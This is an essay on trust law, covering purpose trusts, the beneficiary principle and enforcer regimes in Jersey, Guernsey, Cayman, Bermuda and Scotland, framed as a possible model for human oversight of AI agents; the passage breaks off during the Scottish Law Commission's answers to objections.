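# Trust enforcers as a model for human overseers of AI agents

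## Trusts without beneficiaries and the demand that someone can enforce them

A trust enforcer is a person who makes sure the trustee carries out the trust's purpose, by going to court if necessary, when the trust has no beneficiary who could do so. English law treats most trusts without beneficiaries as void, but since 1989 a number of offshore jurisdictions have passed statutes that permit them, usually with an enforcer. The role is a possible model for people who oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction.

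### The parties to a trust

In a trust, one person holds property and must by law use it for other people or for a purpose. The settlor creates the trust and puts property into it. The trustee, a person or a company, holds and manages the property under the trust's terms. The beneficiaries are the people the trustee holds it for.

Suppose a mother transfers £100,000 to a solicitor to pay for her two children's education. She is the settlor, the solicitor is the trustee and the children are the beneficiaries. The bank account is in the solicitor's name, and the bank follows the solicitor's instructions. If the solicitor spends the money on a car, the children (or an adult acting for them) can go to court. The court can order the solicitor to repay the money, or put another trustee in charge.

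The mother normally cannot do the same. Heape explained in *Non Charitable Purpose Trusts in the Channel Islands* (2008) that a settlor who keeps no interest in the property has no standing under orthodox trust law. Standing is the right to bring a matter before a court or other authority that can order a remedy. Judges act only when someone with standing asks them to, and in an ordinary private trust that person is nearly always a beneficiary.

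A purpose trust is a trust for a non-charitable purpose, such as developing a new alphabet or keeping newspapers independent, with no beneficiary entitled to enforce it. Under the beneficiary principle in English law, a non-charitable trust is void unless it has beneficiaries who can enforce it.

### Morice v Bishop of Durham

Lawyers trace the principle to *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*, which Sir William Grant, the Master of the Rolls, decided in the High Court of Chancery in 1804. Ann Cracherode's will of April 1801 left her personal estate to the Bishop of Durham, who was to pay her debts and legacies and then spend the remainder on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved of. Her next of kin sued for that remainder. The Bishop's answer to the court disclaimed any personal benefit, so both sides accepted that he was a trustee but disagreed about whom, or what,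 he was a trustee for.

Counsel for the family argued that "liberality" was too broad a word for any court to tell whether the Bishop had carried out the trust. It could cover a public exhibition of pictures, they said, and in earlier times it had covered combats between gladiators. Counsel for the Bishop and for the Attorney General replied that the gift was for charity, where courts had long tolerated vague terms. Grant sided with the family. He held that benevolence and liberality included purposes that were not charitable, so the trust failed and the Bishop held the money for the next of kin. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, upheld the decision on appeal in 1805.

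Grant demands two things of a trust. First, a court must be able to control it, because "an uncontrollable power of disposition would be ownership and not trust" (quoted in *The Beneficiary Principle under English law*, a note from the International Tax Planning Association). If no judge could ever tell the Bishop that he had spent the money wrongly, he would own it rather than hold it on trust. Second, there must be a claimant, "somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance."

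Neither demand is much use without the other, because a judge can't act on even a perfectly clear standard until somebody brings a complaint, and can't uphold a complaint if the trust's terms provide no standard for judging the trustee's conduct. Lord Eldon explained that to control a trust, the court must be able to correct bad administration, direct good administration, and carry out the trust itself if the trustee dies.

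The next of kin brought the case and wanted the trust to fail, since they would then take the money. The Bishop and the Attorney General defended the gift as charitable. Once Grant ruled that it was not, nobody had a right to insist that the Bishop spend the money on benevolence. The family had standing to sue him, but their financial interest in the trust's failure made them poor guardians of its purpose.

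Textbooks cite the case as authority for requiring a claimant, although *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On* (Morris, 2020) classes the actual result as a failure of certainty. Lawyers have also disagreed about the purpose of this requirement. On one reading, which ITPA mentions, the objection to purpose trusts is that the property has no owner in the full sense, because nobody is entitled to enjoy it. The House of Lords made that reading harder to sustain in McPhail v Doulton (1970), which concerned discretionary trusts, where the trustee chooses which members of a group will receive anything. No member owns a share before the choice, but each may ask a court to enforce the trust. If enforcement does not depend on ownership there, the lack of an owner cannot be the whole objection to purpose trusts, and the judges in the leading twentieth-century cases emphasised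 enforcement.

### Re Astor and the newspaper shares

Re Astor's Settlement Trusts (1952) tested the rule on a far more ambitious scheme. A settlement held shares in The Observer Limited, the company behind the Sunday newspaper, and directed the trustees to spend income on a list of public-spirited aims that were not charitable in law. Heape records that they included "the preservation of the independence and integrity of newspapers" and the improvement of "good understanding, sympathy and cooperation between nations".

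The Spectator's *Newspaper Trusts* (1952), a short comment from that April, described the case as a friendly action, meant to put the validity of the trust beyond doubt while its principal founder was still alive. Mr Justice Roxburgh nevertheless held the trusts of income void, because the settlement had no beneficiary who could enforce it and because its purposes were too uncertain. He did not need to find that the trustees had done anything wrong, since the rule requires that a court be able to correct them if they ever did.

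If the trustees had later spent the income on conferences in pleasant places and claimed that this promoted international understanding, none of the many people with reason to care about the trust's aims could have asked a judge to order the trustees to pursue them. The trustees would have been the defendants. The founder had given the shares away, and could at most have claimed property back on the ground that the trust had failed. The Attorney General enforces charitable trusts, but this trust was not charitable. Editors and reporters might well have gained from an independent press, but the settlement gave them no right to the income or to the trustees' performance, and it gave none to readers, whose interest was even more indirect.

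Roxburgh was concerned partly about scale. He was uneasy about large funds "which no court and no department of state can control" (quoted in Wilde, 2022, *Trusts of imperfect obligation*).

The Spectator treated the setback as minor. It reported that the provisions on the trustees' powers and the continuity of the trust had survived, that only the allocation of profits had failed, for uncertainty, and that this was easy to put right. This understated the problem, because better drafting could have cured only the vagueness. Even a precise list of payments to the cause of press freedom would have faced the objection that nobody was entitled to enforce them. The magazine also called the aims "charitable", but they were not charitable in law. If they had been, the Attorney General could have enforced the trust. The Spectator was not a neutral observer, since it named itself among the papers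 with similar safeguards.

Two decisions by higher courts in 1959 supported Roxburgh's view. In *Leahy v Attorney-General of New South Wales*, the Privy Council, the London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth and offshore jurisdictions, reasoned that a purpose "cannot sue". Heape considers *Leahy* the more directly relevant authority offshore, where legislatures later created the role of enforcer.

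The Court of Appeal decided *Re Endacott, decd.; Corpe v Endacott* (1959) six months later. Albert Endacott had left the rest of his estate, about £20,000 according to ITPA, to the parish council of North Tawton in Devon to provide "some useful memorial to myself". The council argued that these words only explained his motive, so it could keep the money outright. Lord Evershed, the Master of the Rolls, held that the words imposed an obligation. Counsel for the Attorney General argued that a useful memorial meant a benefit to the people of North Tawton, which would make the trust charitable. Lord Evershed rejected that too, because a memorial could be useful without being useful to them in particular. He held that a non-charitable trust needs "ascertained or ascertainable beneficiaries", so the gift failed, even though the proposed trustee was a public body and presumably honest.

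### Other reasons purpose trusts fail

Morice, Re Astor and Re Endacott all involved both vague purposes and missing claimants, so the two defects are easy to confuse. Re Shaw (1957) shows the difference more clearly. The playwright George Bernard Shaw left money to develop a forty-letter alphabet and to have one of his plays transcribed into it. A judge could tell whether trustees had done this, but the gift still failed on the beneficiary principle, as ITPA notes.

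A trust can also fail because its purpose is uncertain, even when someone is ready to sue to enforce it. If a trust were "for useful things", a willing claimant would have nothing definite to demand. ITPA adds that English law requires certainty even in the rare cases where it waives the need for a beneficiary.

The law also limits how long a private purpose can tie up property. Morris gives the limit as the lifetime of a specified living person plus 21 years, or 21 years if the trust names nobody. A trust to maintain a particular tomb in perpetuity would break this rule even if its terms were clear and the family watched over it closely.

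Courts can also refuse a trust as capricious, though they rarely do. In Brown v Burdett (1882) a testator directed trustees to block up almost all the rooms of a house for twenty years. The purpose was entirely certain, and twenty years fell within the time limit. Morris treats the case as the clear English example of a trust that failed because it wasted property for no good reason, at the expense of whoever would otherwise have had the use of it. Finally, a trust may fail because nobody could administer it in practice. Naming a person to sue the trustee would cure none of these four defects, because it answers only the objection that the trust has no one to enforce it.

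### Charities, animals and monuments

Charitable trusts are the main exception to the beneficiary principle. They too serve purposes, and a gift to relieve poverty need not name any poor person. The Attorney General, the Crown's senior law officer, is responsible for enforcing them. ITPA calls this arrangement somewhat artificial, but it provides someone with both the duty and the standing to take trustees to court, which the trust in Re Astor lacked. The Attorney General has no such role for private purposes, so trustees could treat the property as their own and nobody would have standing to sue.

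Charity also gets relief from the demand for certainty. Grant held in *Morice v The Bishop of Durham* that a charitable gift does not fail because its terms are general, since the King or the court will direct how to apply it. Counsel for the Bishop had given a striking instance, a gift to the poor in general. The court could hardly divide it among every poor person in the kingdom, so it spent the money on keeping forty poor boys at Christ's Hospital, a charity school. This generosity has a boundary. Purposes count as charitable only if they appear in a statute of 1601 or are close enough to those that do, and Ann Cracherode's "liberality" was not. (Modern legislation has its own list.)

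The remaining exceptions are small. English courts have upheld trusts to build or maintain graves and monuments, trusts to look after particular animals and, probably, trusts for private religious ceremonies for the dead. Lawyers call them trusts of imperfect obligation, because the trustee has a duty that nobody can enforce. Wilde's examples include the painter J. M. W. Turner's gift for a monument to himself in St Paul's Cathedral, another testator's gift for a monument to his wife's first husband, and a third's provision for his horses and hounds. The list has been closed since Re Endacott, where Lord Evershed thought these cases anomalous and refused to extend them. The best explanation Wilde can find for them is that ordinary people expect such gifts to be valid.

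Even these trusts must eventually end, but judges have not been strict about this, and Morris is scathing about two of their decisions. Re Dean (1889), the case of the horses and hounds, allowed a term of up to fifty years. In Re Haines (1952), the judge upheld a trust for a cat, reasoning that cats live about sixteen years.

In Trimmer v Danby (1856), the judge supposed that nobody could compel Turner's executors to raise the monument, but he let them go ahead because they were willing. Courts have sometimes tried to bind the trustee a little more firmly. In Pettingall v Pettingall (1842), a testator had left £50 a year for the upkeep of his favourite black mare. The court released the money in return for the trustee's undertaking to carry out the trust, and allowed the parties to return to court if something went wrong.

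That order, which some writers see as an enforcement mechanism, is a weak one. The person most likely to return to court is the residuary legatee, who receives whatever is left of the estate. That person has a reason to stop the trustee pocketing the money but, as Morris points out, none to see it spent on the mare. Wilde doubts that the court would order performance even if asked, and thinks it would hand over the fund instead. He also raises a question that is hard to answer: if the order did solve the problem, why have judges not used it to rescue every purpose trust?

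According to Wilde, these trusts depend mainly on the honesty and decency of trustees, backed by the criminal law. The police may act if a trustee steals the fund, but not if the trustee puts the monument in the wrong cemetery. The duty still matters, because most trustees probably do what they understand the law to require whether or not anyone can sue them. But the evidence for relying on conscience comes from trusts with modest sums, simple tasks and trustees whom the dead person chose with care, and Roxburgh was not prepared to rely on conscience for a newspaper fortune.

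An AI agent pursuing a goal can leave a similar gap. Its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it and gives it its goal, tools and budget, may write down exactly what the agent is for and what it must not do. But the people affected by its actions may still have no way to monitor it, or to hold it or its operator to account. A written goal, like a trust's purpose, cannot enforce itself, so someone must have the job of enforcing it.

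## How Jersey, Cayman, Bermuda and Scotland provide for enforcement

Legislatures that permitted purpose trusts had to decide who would enforce them. Jersey and Guernsey treat a purpose trust as invalid unless its terms provide for an enforcer. Under a Cayman Islands regime, only enforcers may sue, even when the trust also benefits living people. Bermuda once required an enforcer but now just lists the people who may go to court. A Scottish Act of 2024 makes having an enforcer optional. The choice matters most when an enforcer dies or stops paying attention, because a trustee who has breached the trust then has good reason to leave the post empty.

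### Jersey and Guernsey

Jersey has allowed purpose trusts since 1996, when its legislature added Articles 12 to 14 to the *Trusts (Jersey) Law 1984*. A trust for a non-charitable purpose is valid there if its terms provide for the appointment of an enforcer, and for a new appointment whenever there is no enforcer. A trust that names an enforcer but doesn't provide for successors fails this test, even if the named enforcer is able and willing to act.

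The test applies to the trust's terms, so the trust remains valid if the enforcer later dies. Article 21 then requires the trustee to have a new one appointed. Article 13 requires the enforcer to enforce the trust's non-charitable purposes. A Jersey enforcer therefore lacks a beneficiary's freedom to overlook a breach, for example to keep the peace in the family.

Under Article 51, the Attorney General, the trustee, the enforcer or a beneficiary may ask the Royal Court, Jersey's main court, for an order about the trust. Anyone else, including the settlor, needs the court's permission. Jersey's Attorney General therefore has a role in private purpose trusts that the English Attorney General lacks, but has no duty to act.

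Guernsey law treated purpose trusts as invalid until 17 March 2008, when the Trusts (Guernsey) Law 2007 came into force. Heape, who analysed the bill shortly before then, found that it followed Jersey's scheme closely and contained the same two conditions. Unlike in Jersey, a Guernsey settlor may apply to the court without permission. The bill defined a settlor as anyone who "directly or indirectly provides trust property", so a founder who passed the money through a nominee would still count. HM Procureur, Guernsey's equivalent of the Attorney General, may also apply.

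Guernsey trustees have slightly different duties depending on whether a trust has no enforcer or an unsuitable one. If there is no enforcer, the trustee must take "such steps as are necessary" to secure one, which may be none if the settlor has the power to appoint and is already using it. If the trustee has reason to believe that an existing enforcer is unwilling, unfit or unable to act, the trustee must apply to the court for a replacement. That duty seems to apply even when the settlor is already removing that enforcer. Heape suggested bringing the two rules into line.

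Heape also questioned why a missing clause should invalidate the whole trust when the Royal Court can appoint an enforcer and the trustee has a duty to seek one. A trust does not fail merely because its terms omit a procedure for appointing trustees. He regarded the condition as a relic of the beneficiary principle. It could also apply to trusts it was not meant for, because the bill defined "purpose" as any purpose, whether or not it benefits anyone. Read literally, that might include an ordinary pension fund set up "for the sole purpose" of paying retirement benefits, which would then be invalid for lack of an enforcer. Heape expected the courts to read the definition more narrowly.

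The condition still has some merit, because it forces the settlor to plan for the enforcer's death at the outset, when adding a clause takes almost no effort. But if the settlor forgets, the purpose suffers, while the trustee, who may have had a professional duty to notice, loses little.

Recent reforms in both islands have not changed these rules. Jersey's parliament adopted the *Trusts (Jersey) Amendment Law* on 12 December 2025, to take effect seven days after the Royal Court registers it. It does not amend Articles 12 to 14, but it does restrict beneficiaries' right to end a trust. The beneficiaries of a Jersey trust can normally require the trustee to end it and hand over the property if they are all adults and all agree. They will lose that right if the trust's terms also provide for spending on a purpose, charitable or not. For example, if a trust existed both to run a newspaper and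 to pay pensions to its retired staff, the pensioners could not agree among themselves to end the trust and take its shares in the newspaper.

The same amendment makes a sole trustee's resignation ineffective if it would leave the trust with no trustee, but it adds no similar rule for a sole enforcer.

Guernsey is making a similar change for trusts that combine beneficiaries and purposes, according to the law firm Carey Olsen's briefing *Proposed amendments to the Trusts (Guernsey) Law, 2007* (2026). The proposals would also let more protectors apply to the court without permission. A protector is someone other than the trustee who has powers over a trust, such as the power to replace the trustee. The briefing lists no change to the requirement for an enforcer. Guernsey's parliament approved the proposals on 20 May 2026, and officials are now drafting the legislation, according to Mourant's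 *Amendments to Guernsey's trusts law* (2026).

### The Cayman Islands

Cayman introduced its Special Trusts (Alternative Regime), or STAR, in 1997, and it now forms Part VIII of the islands' Trusts Act. Under the *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)*, settlors must opt in through a written trust document declaring that Part VIII applies. A STAR trust may serve people, purposes or both, and the purposes may be charitable or not.

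Whatever the mixture, only an enforcer may enforce a STAR trust. Section 100 of the Act gives a beneficiary no standing to do so, according to an article on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' briefings. A beneficiary can sue only if the trust's terms or the court have also made that person an enforcer.

Heape illustrated the advantage with the example of a trust "for the cultural education of my grandchildren". In Guernsey it may be unclear whether this is a trust for the grandchildren or for a purpose, so the grandchildren and the enforcer could end up in court over which of them has the right to challenge the trustee. If the judge decided it was a trust for the grandchildren, the enforcer would have no duty or powers under the statute. In Cayman this dispute could not arise, because the enforcer has standing either way.

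The rule prevents disputes over standing, but it also excludes the relatives most likely to question the trustee. If the trustee wastes the money and the enforcer does not care, the grandchildren can do nothing. Some settlors may welcome this. The Mondaq article notes that STAR trusts often appeal to people who want to limit what their families learn about their wealth.

Cayman enforcers need not have a duty to act. The statute defines standing to enforce as "the right or duty to bring an action", and a provision that Heape quotes refers to an enforcer's duties, "if any". A settlor could apparently give a grandchild the right to sue as an enforcer and let the grandchild decide whether to use it. In Jersey, the statute imposes a duty on the enforcer.

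In Cayman, a STAR trust can be valid without a clause about enforcers. If it has no enforcer, the trustee must apply to the court to appoint one, and faces a penalty for failing to do so. Heape preferred this to the Channel Islands' approach because the trust survives and the trustee has a reason to act. The trustee must also be, or include, a trust company licensed in Cayman, so it has a licence to protect. Even so, the system relies on trustees to report when they have no enforcer supervising them.

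Another part of the *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* avoids that problem by using a public official. A settlor who registers a certain kind of discretionary trust can ask that the beneficiaries have no rights against the trustees. They then cannot inspect the accounts, and the court may not hear an action they bring. Their rights pass to the Registrar of Trusts, who answers to the Cabinet and must pay anything recovered back to the trustees. Officials can be inattentive too, but one who dies is soon replaced.

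### Bermuda

Bermuda was the first offshore jurisdiction to legislate. Part II of its *Trusts (Special Provisions) Act 1989*, in force from 31 January 1990, originally required an enforcer. Cedar Trust's *The Offshore Purpose Trust* (1997), a guide for practitioners, set out the conditions. The document creating the trust had to appoint an enforcer and provide for a successor. At least one trustee had to be a "designated person", such as a barrister, a chartered accountant or a trust company in Bermuda. The purpose had to be "specific, reasonable and possible", and the trust could last no more than 100 years.

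The Act did not require the enforcer to be independent or describe what the enforcer should do. Cedar Trust inferred the enforcer would have to monitor the trustee and act when the trustee went wrong. The Act had much firmer rules about vacancies. A designated trustee who had reason to believe the enforcer was dead, unwilling, unfit or incapable had to inform the Attorney General and send a copy of the trust document. The Attorney General could then ask the court to appoint someone.

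The designated trustee also had to keep a register of its purpose trusts, listing each trust's purpose and the name and address of its enforcer. Bermuda's Attorney General could see the register, but the public could not. A trustee who failed to keep it faced penalties.

By 1998 Bermuda's competitors had caught up. The Royal Gazette's *Finance Minister tables new trust amendment act* reported the debate on a bill to loosen the rules by removing the designated trustee and the register. Grant Gibbons, the finance minister, told the House of Assembly that Bermuda had become "a little old-fashioned". He said it had built safeguards into the original Act because purpose trusts were then so new.

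Lawyers disagree about when Bermuda dropped the enforcer requirement. *Bermuda trust law* (Fife 2022), a review of thirty years of developments, attributes the change to a 2009 amendment. The Act's own notes suggest 1998, since they record that a new Part II replaced the old one on 1 September that year. The new section 12A requires the purpose of a purpose trust to be certain enough to carry out, lawful, and not contrary to public policy, but it does not require an enforcer. Section 12B, which lists the people who may apply to enforce the trust, has no note of any later amendment.

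The notes record one change to section 12A in 2009, the repeal of subsection (5) on 1 August. Bermuda abolished its limit on how long most trusts could last on the same day, and the subsection just before the repealed one deals with duration, so the repeal was very probably part of that reform. The consolidated Act does not reproduce the repealed words, so the point is not certain, but 1998 is the much more likely date.

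Since then, Bermuda has relied on a list of possible applicants. Under section 12B the Supreme Court may enforce a purpose trust at the request of:

- a person appointed by or under the trust for this purpose
- the settlor, unless the trust document provides otherwise
- a trustee
- anyone else whom the court considers to have "sufficient interest" in enforcement.

The Attorney General may apply only after satisfying the court that nobody on the list is able and willing to do so. A person with sufficient interest can ask the court to enforce the purposes, but only the appointed person, the settlor and the trustee may propose a scheme to vary them.

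The list makes it less likely that a trust will be left with no one to enforce it. Under the old Act, trustees had to tell the Attorney General when an enforcer died, and the Attorney General could then seek a new one. The present Act lets the Attorney General enforce the trust directly, but it drops the reporting duty, which was the main source of information about when to step in. The Attorney General may therefore never learn that a trust needs enforcing.

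A court can also read "sufficient interest" broadly. In a 2014 case, *Trustees 1–4 v Attorney General*, a man was suing on behalf of his late father's estate, arguing that his father had never properly consented to putting assets into four purpose trusts. In related proceedings, he wanted to see the trustees' legal advice. The judge held that he "stood in the shoes of the settlor" and had sufficient interest in enforcing the trusts. *Purpose Trusts* (Robinson, 2014), a comment on the ruling, objected that section 12B gives standing to the settlor but not to the settlor's estate, and that the son wanted to attack the trusts rather than enforce them.

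Robinson's second objection is stronger. Like Ann Cracherode's next of kin in *Morice*, the son stood to gain if the trusts failed, so the words "sufficient interest in the enforcement of the trust" should exclude him. According to Robinson, this was the first reported decision on Bermuda purpose trusts in the 25 years since the Act, so courts have had little chance to decide who else might qualify.

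A Cayman trust can change its governing law if its terms allow this and the new law recognises the trust as valid. Fife describes a 2018 Bermuda case about settlements that began as STAR trusts and later adopted Bermuda law. A settlor's widow or a former employee who had no standing under Cayman law might gain it after such a move.

### Scotland

Scotland is the recent onshore example. The *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024* has a chapter on private purpose trusts, in which a trustee holds property for a specific purpose that is neither charitable nor public, and not solely for a specific beneficiary. The chapter probably adds rules for an existing kind of trust, since the *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* record the view of the Scottish Law Commission, which advises on law reform, that Scots law already allows such trusts.

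In Scotland, the enforcer is called a supervisor. The truster (the Scots term for the settlor) may provide for a supervisor but does not have to, and a trustee cannot hold the post. A supervisor owes a duty of care and fiduciary duties, which means they must use the role for the trust's purpose and not for personal advantage.

People other than supervisors can also seek enforcement. Under section 47, any person "with an interest in the purpose" of the trust may ask the court to order steps towards fulfilling it. Such a person does not need the court's permission first, whereas a stranger to the trust would in Jersey.

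Section 50's list of a supervisor's rights closely resembles the STAR provision on enforcers that Heape quotes. Both give the office-holder a beneficiary's rights to sue, to receive information and to obtain remedies for a breach of trust. In Cayman those rights replace the beneficiaries' own, whereas in Scotland they exist alongside other people's right to apply to the court. Section 50 allows a Scottish trust document to limit the supervisor's rights, but section 47 doesn't allow it to limit the right to apply, so it seems that a truster could not prevent interested people from going to court.

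The court may appoint a supervisor if the trust requires one but appointing one without the court's help is impossible, difficult or inexpedient. It may also do so if no capable, willing and fit supervisor exists or can be traced. The trustees or anyone with "an interest in the trust" may apply, but nobody has to. The post can also become vacant quickly, because a supervisor's written resignation takes effect when the trustees receive it, unless it is meant to make a breach of trust easier.

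None of this is in force yet. In September 2026 the official text of the Act still marked the section on supervisors as prospective. Siobhian Brown, the responsible minister, wrote to a parliamentary committee on 30 May 2024 that she aimed to bring the Act into force together with a separate order on pension trusts. The *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2024* brought some provisions into force early, including powers to remove unfit trustees. Once the chapter starts, it will apply to existing trusts as well as new ones.

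### The schemes compared

| Law | Must the trust provide for an enforcer? | Who may ask a court to enforce the trust? | What happens if the post is empty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey, since 1996 | Yes, and for successors | Enforcer, trustee, beneficiary or Attorney General; others with permission | The trustee must secure a new appointment |
| Guernsey, since 2008 | Yes, and for successors | Enforcer, trustee, settlor or HM Procureur; others with permission | The trustee must secure a new appointment |
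| Cayman (STAR), since 1997 | No | Enforcers only | The trustee must apply to the court, and faces a penalty for failing to |
| Bermuda, 1990 to 1998 | Yes, and for a successor | Enforcer | The trustee had to tell the Attorney General, who could seek a new enforcer |
| Bermuda, since 1998 | No | Appointed person, trustee, settlor (unless excluded) or anyone with sufficient interest; the Attorney General as a last resort | Nobody has a duty to fill it |
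| Scotland, 2024 Act (not in force) | No | Supervisor or anyone with an interest in the purpose | The court may appoint a supervisor, but nobody has to ask |

### A newspaper sold while the post is empty

An invented case shows how much these differences matter. Nora Finch owns a regional newspaper, the Harbour Courier. She transfers the shares in its publishing company to a trust company as trustee, which must use them to keep the paper independent of political parties and local business interests. She names a retired journalist as enforcer, and the trust document lets the trustee appoint the enforcer's successor.

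The enforcer dies and the trustee does not appoint a replacement. Eight months later, the trustee sells the shares to a property developer whose planning applications the paper has been investigating. Finch and the paper's editor are horrified.

**Jersey.** The trust is valid because its terms provided for a successor. The trustee has broken its duties to secure a new enforcer and to keep the paper independent. Only the trustee, which made the sale, has a duty to act. The Attorney General may take the matter to the Royal Court without permission, but would first have to learn of it. Finch and the editor need the court's permission to apply, and they have a good case for it because nobody else is defending the paper.

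Whether they can recover the paper depends partly on what the developer knew. Jersey law has protected buyers who act in good faith without "actual notice" of a breach of trust. The new amendment replaces "actual notice" with "notice", which may make it easier to challenge a developer who ought to have known that the shares were not for sale.

Finch is better off in Guernsey because, as the settlor, she can go to court without permission. HM Procureur can too, but the editor still needs permission.

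**Cayman.** If this is a STAR trust, neither Finch nor the editor can sue. If the trust also paid pensions to retired reporters, they couldn't sue either, because beneficiaries have no standing. The trustee must ask the court to appoint a new enforcer. Finch can remind the trustee of the penalty for not doing so, but a trustee willing to sell the paper to the developer may also be willing to risk the penalty. Until there is a new enforcer, nobody can sue to enforce the trust.

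**Bermuda.** Finch may apply to the Supreme Court unless the trust document excludes her. The editor would have to show sufficient interest, which should not be hard for someone whose work the trust was meant to protect. An ordinary reader would find it harder. The Attorney General cannot apply while Finch is able and willing to. If Finch had died as well as the enforcer, her son might try to rely on the 2014 ruling, but he might prefer to argue that the trust had failed and the money from the sale was now his. Before September 1998, the Act would have required the trustee to report the enforcer's death to the Attorney General, possibly months before the sale.

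**Scotland.** No one can use the new chapter until it comes into force. After that, the editor could ask the court to order the trustee to take steps to fulfil the purpose, without waiting for a supervisor. Asking the court to appoint a supervisor might be harder, because the applicant must have an interest in the trust, and an editor who receives nothing from the trust may have an interest only in its purpose. Finch could not rely on being the truster but would also have to show an interest in the purpose, and the chapter does not define what counts as such an interest.

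## The case that an enforcer can replace a beneficiary

The Channel Islands, Cayman and Bermuda needed statutes to make enforcers acceptable. David Hayton, a trusts scholar, argued in the *Law Quarterly Review* in 2001 that nothing in the basic idea of a trust rules out enforcers. In his view, a trustee must answer to somebody, but that person need not benefit from the trust.

### A trustee who answers to somebody

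A beneficiary normally benefits from the trust property and can take the trustee to court. Hayton argues that only the second role is essential, and that the settlor can give it to someone else. He rejects the orthodox view, which he summarises as "Just as a car needs an engine, so a trust needs a beneficiary" (quoted in Brown and Iwobi, *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales*, 2025).

Chiok's student essay *Do proponents of the human beneficiary principle misunderstand the fundamental principles* sets out Hayton's argument, though it disagrees with him. The argument starts from Grant's demand in *Morice v The Bishop of Durham* for "somebody" who can ask a court to enforce the trust. Grant did not say that this person had to be a beneficiary, and no English court has ruled on a non-charitable purpose trust whose own terms provide for enforcement. On this view, cases such as *Re Astor*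 leave open whether an enforcer can replace a beneficiary.

Hayton's last step is an argument from foreign trusts. He expects English courts to recognise most purpose trusts from places that provide for enforcement, under the Recognition of Trusts Act 1987. If an English court would uphold a Jersey trust for an independent newspaper, he argues, the same trust should not fail because an English lawyer drafted it. This is the weakest part of his argument, because English law can recognise an arrangement made abroad without allowing people to make it in England, as it does with some polygamous marriages.

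The reading of *Morice* is also open to challenge. Paul Matthews, a leading critic of enforcers, thinks the case was mainly about certainty and that later decisions state the need for a beneficiary more plainly. In *Re Endacott*, for example, Lord Evershed spoke of "beneficiaries". Hayton can reply that no enforcer was involved in that case, but a trial judge would still find it hard to depart from the Court of Appeal's words. Hayton's argument is therefore more useful to a legislature or the Supreme Court.

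Charities support his argument better. If the trustees of a soup kitchen spend its money on themselves, the Attorney General can sue them despite not benefiting from the charity. Chiok answers that charity began in the church courts and that the Court of Chancery fitted it into the law of trusts by historical accident. That history explains how English law came to accept one claimant who doesn't benefit, but not why it couldn't accept another.

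Hayton's supporters also rely on *Barclays Bank v Quistclose Investments* (1970). Quistclose had lent Rolls Razor money to pay a dividend, but the company became insolvent before paying it. The House of Lords held that the money was on trust for Quistclose once the dividend could not be paid. Mark Pawlowski treats the lender as a limited kind of enforcer, because it can hold the borrower to the purpose of the loan. But Lord Millett later explained these arrangements as trusts for the lender from the start, with a power for the borrower to spend the money on the agreed purpose. Later courts have followed that explanation, which makes Quistclose a beneficiary and not just an enforcer.

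Some reformers say the supposed rule is not very old. Brown and Iwobi report Paul Baxendale-Walker's count of 65 cases in which English courts upheld purpose trusts, 52 of them in the higher courts. So many exceptions make the rule look less firm, but they don't show that those judges would have accepted an appointed enforcer.

### The sports ground in Re Denley

The English decision closest to Hayton's position concerned a sports ground in Cheltenham. A company called H. H. Martyn put the land in trust in 1936. Its employees could use the ground for twopence a week, and the trustees could let other people use it too. If the employees no longer wanted it, the land was to go to a hospital.

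Mr Justice Goff upheld the trust in *Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969). He thought the beneficiary principle was aimed at purposes that are "abstract or impersonal", where nobody has standing to sue. A trust that directly or indirectly benefits identifiable people was, in general, "outside the mischief of the beneficiary principle". If the trustees had let the ground to a scrap dealer, the employees could have asked a court to stop them. The court could also have ordered the trustees to let the employees in.

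On one reading, the employees had standing without owning anything. Morris reads the case this way and thinks Goff was wrong, but accepts that the decision is still good law.

In the article *Re Denley* (2023), Wilde argues instead that the employees in that case were ordinary beneficiaries with an unusual benefit, a right to use land rather than to receive money or property. Goff checked that they formed a sufficiently certain class, as a judge would for beneficiaries. When a settlor names a purpose that is meant to benefit particular people, courts usually treat it as a trust for those people. In *Re Osoba* (1979), a man had left property to train his daughter "up to university grade", and the court held that all the property was hers even though she had finished her education.

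In Re Grant's Will Trusts (1979), Mr Justice Vinelott also fitted the sports ground trust into orthodox law by treating it as a kind of discretionary trust. Morris objects that the trustees did not choose which employees could play, because that depended on who paid the subscription. He also points out that Goff called the employees "individuals" and avoided calling them beneficiaries.

Whether people are classed as beneficiaries or enforcers can greatly affect their rights. Wilde imagines a will that leaves £1 million solely to buy the testator's son and daughter-in-law shares in a particular bank. As beneficiaries, the couple could ask for the money instead, but as enforcers of a purpose they could insist only on the shares. Wilde argues that treating this as a purpose trust would therefore reduce the couple's rights even though it would already be valid as a trust for people. In 2022 the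 High Court treated a trust much like the one in Re Denley as a trust for beneficiaries.

Even if Morris is right about what Goff decided, the case only partly supports Hayton's argument. The employees may not have owned the ground, but they used it, so they would have noticed a locked gate and had a reason to complain. An enforcer with nothing to gain from the trust may not notice a similar problem and has no personal reason to complain about it.

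### The STAR regime

Morris cites Antony Duckworth's article "Star Trusts" (2013) alongside Hayton's for the view that the person who enforces a trust need not benefit from it. Cayman's STAR regime goes further than Hayton's argument requires, because it bars even existing beneficiaries from enforcing the trust.

A settlor can choose an enforcer for competence, whereas beneficiaries often hold their position by birth. Beneficiaries' self-interest makes them watch the trustee, but it can also lead them to oppose the trust's purpose. For example, a retired editor may protect a newspaper held in trust better than a founder's grandson who would rather have the money.

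*The Law Reform Committee's Report on the Enactment of Non-Charitable Purpose Trusts* (Jamieson and Chan, 2021) describes a similar advantage for family businesses. If a purpose trust owns the company, the settlor's relatives cannot end the trust and sell the company.

### Why law reformers agreed

The Scottish Law Commission's *Report on Trust Law* (2014) considered four objections to private purpose trusts and thought it could answer all of them.

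**Perpetuity.** Scots law has never had a rule against perpetuities, so the Commission saw no difficulty in a purpose that lasts indefinitely.

**Uncertainty.** Settlors and their lawyers must state the purpose clearly. If they don't, the trust may fail, just as a vague public trust may.

**Public policy.** Scots law already requires every trust to produce an identifiable benefit and to pursue lawful ends. These requirements should rule out a trust like the one in *Brown v Burdett*, which was meant to keep a house blocked up.

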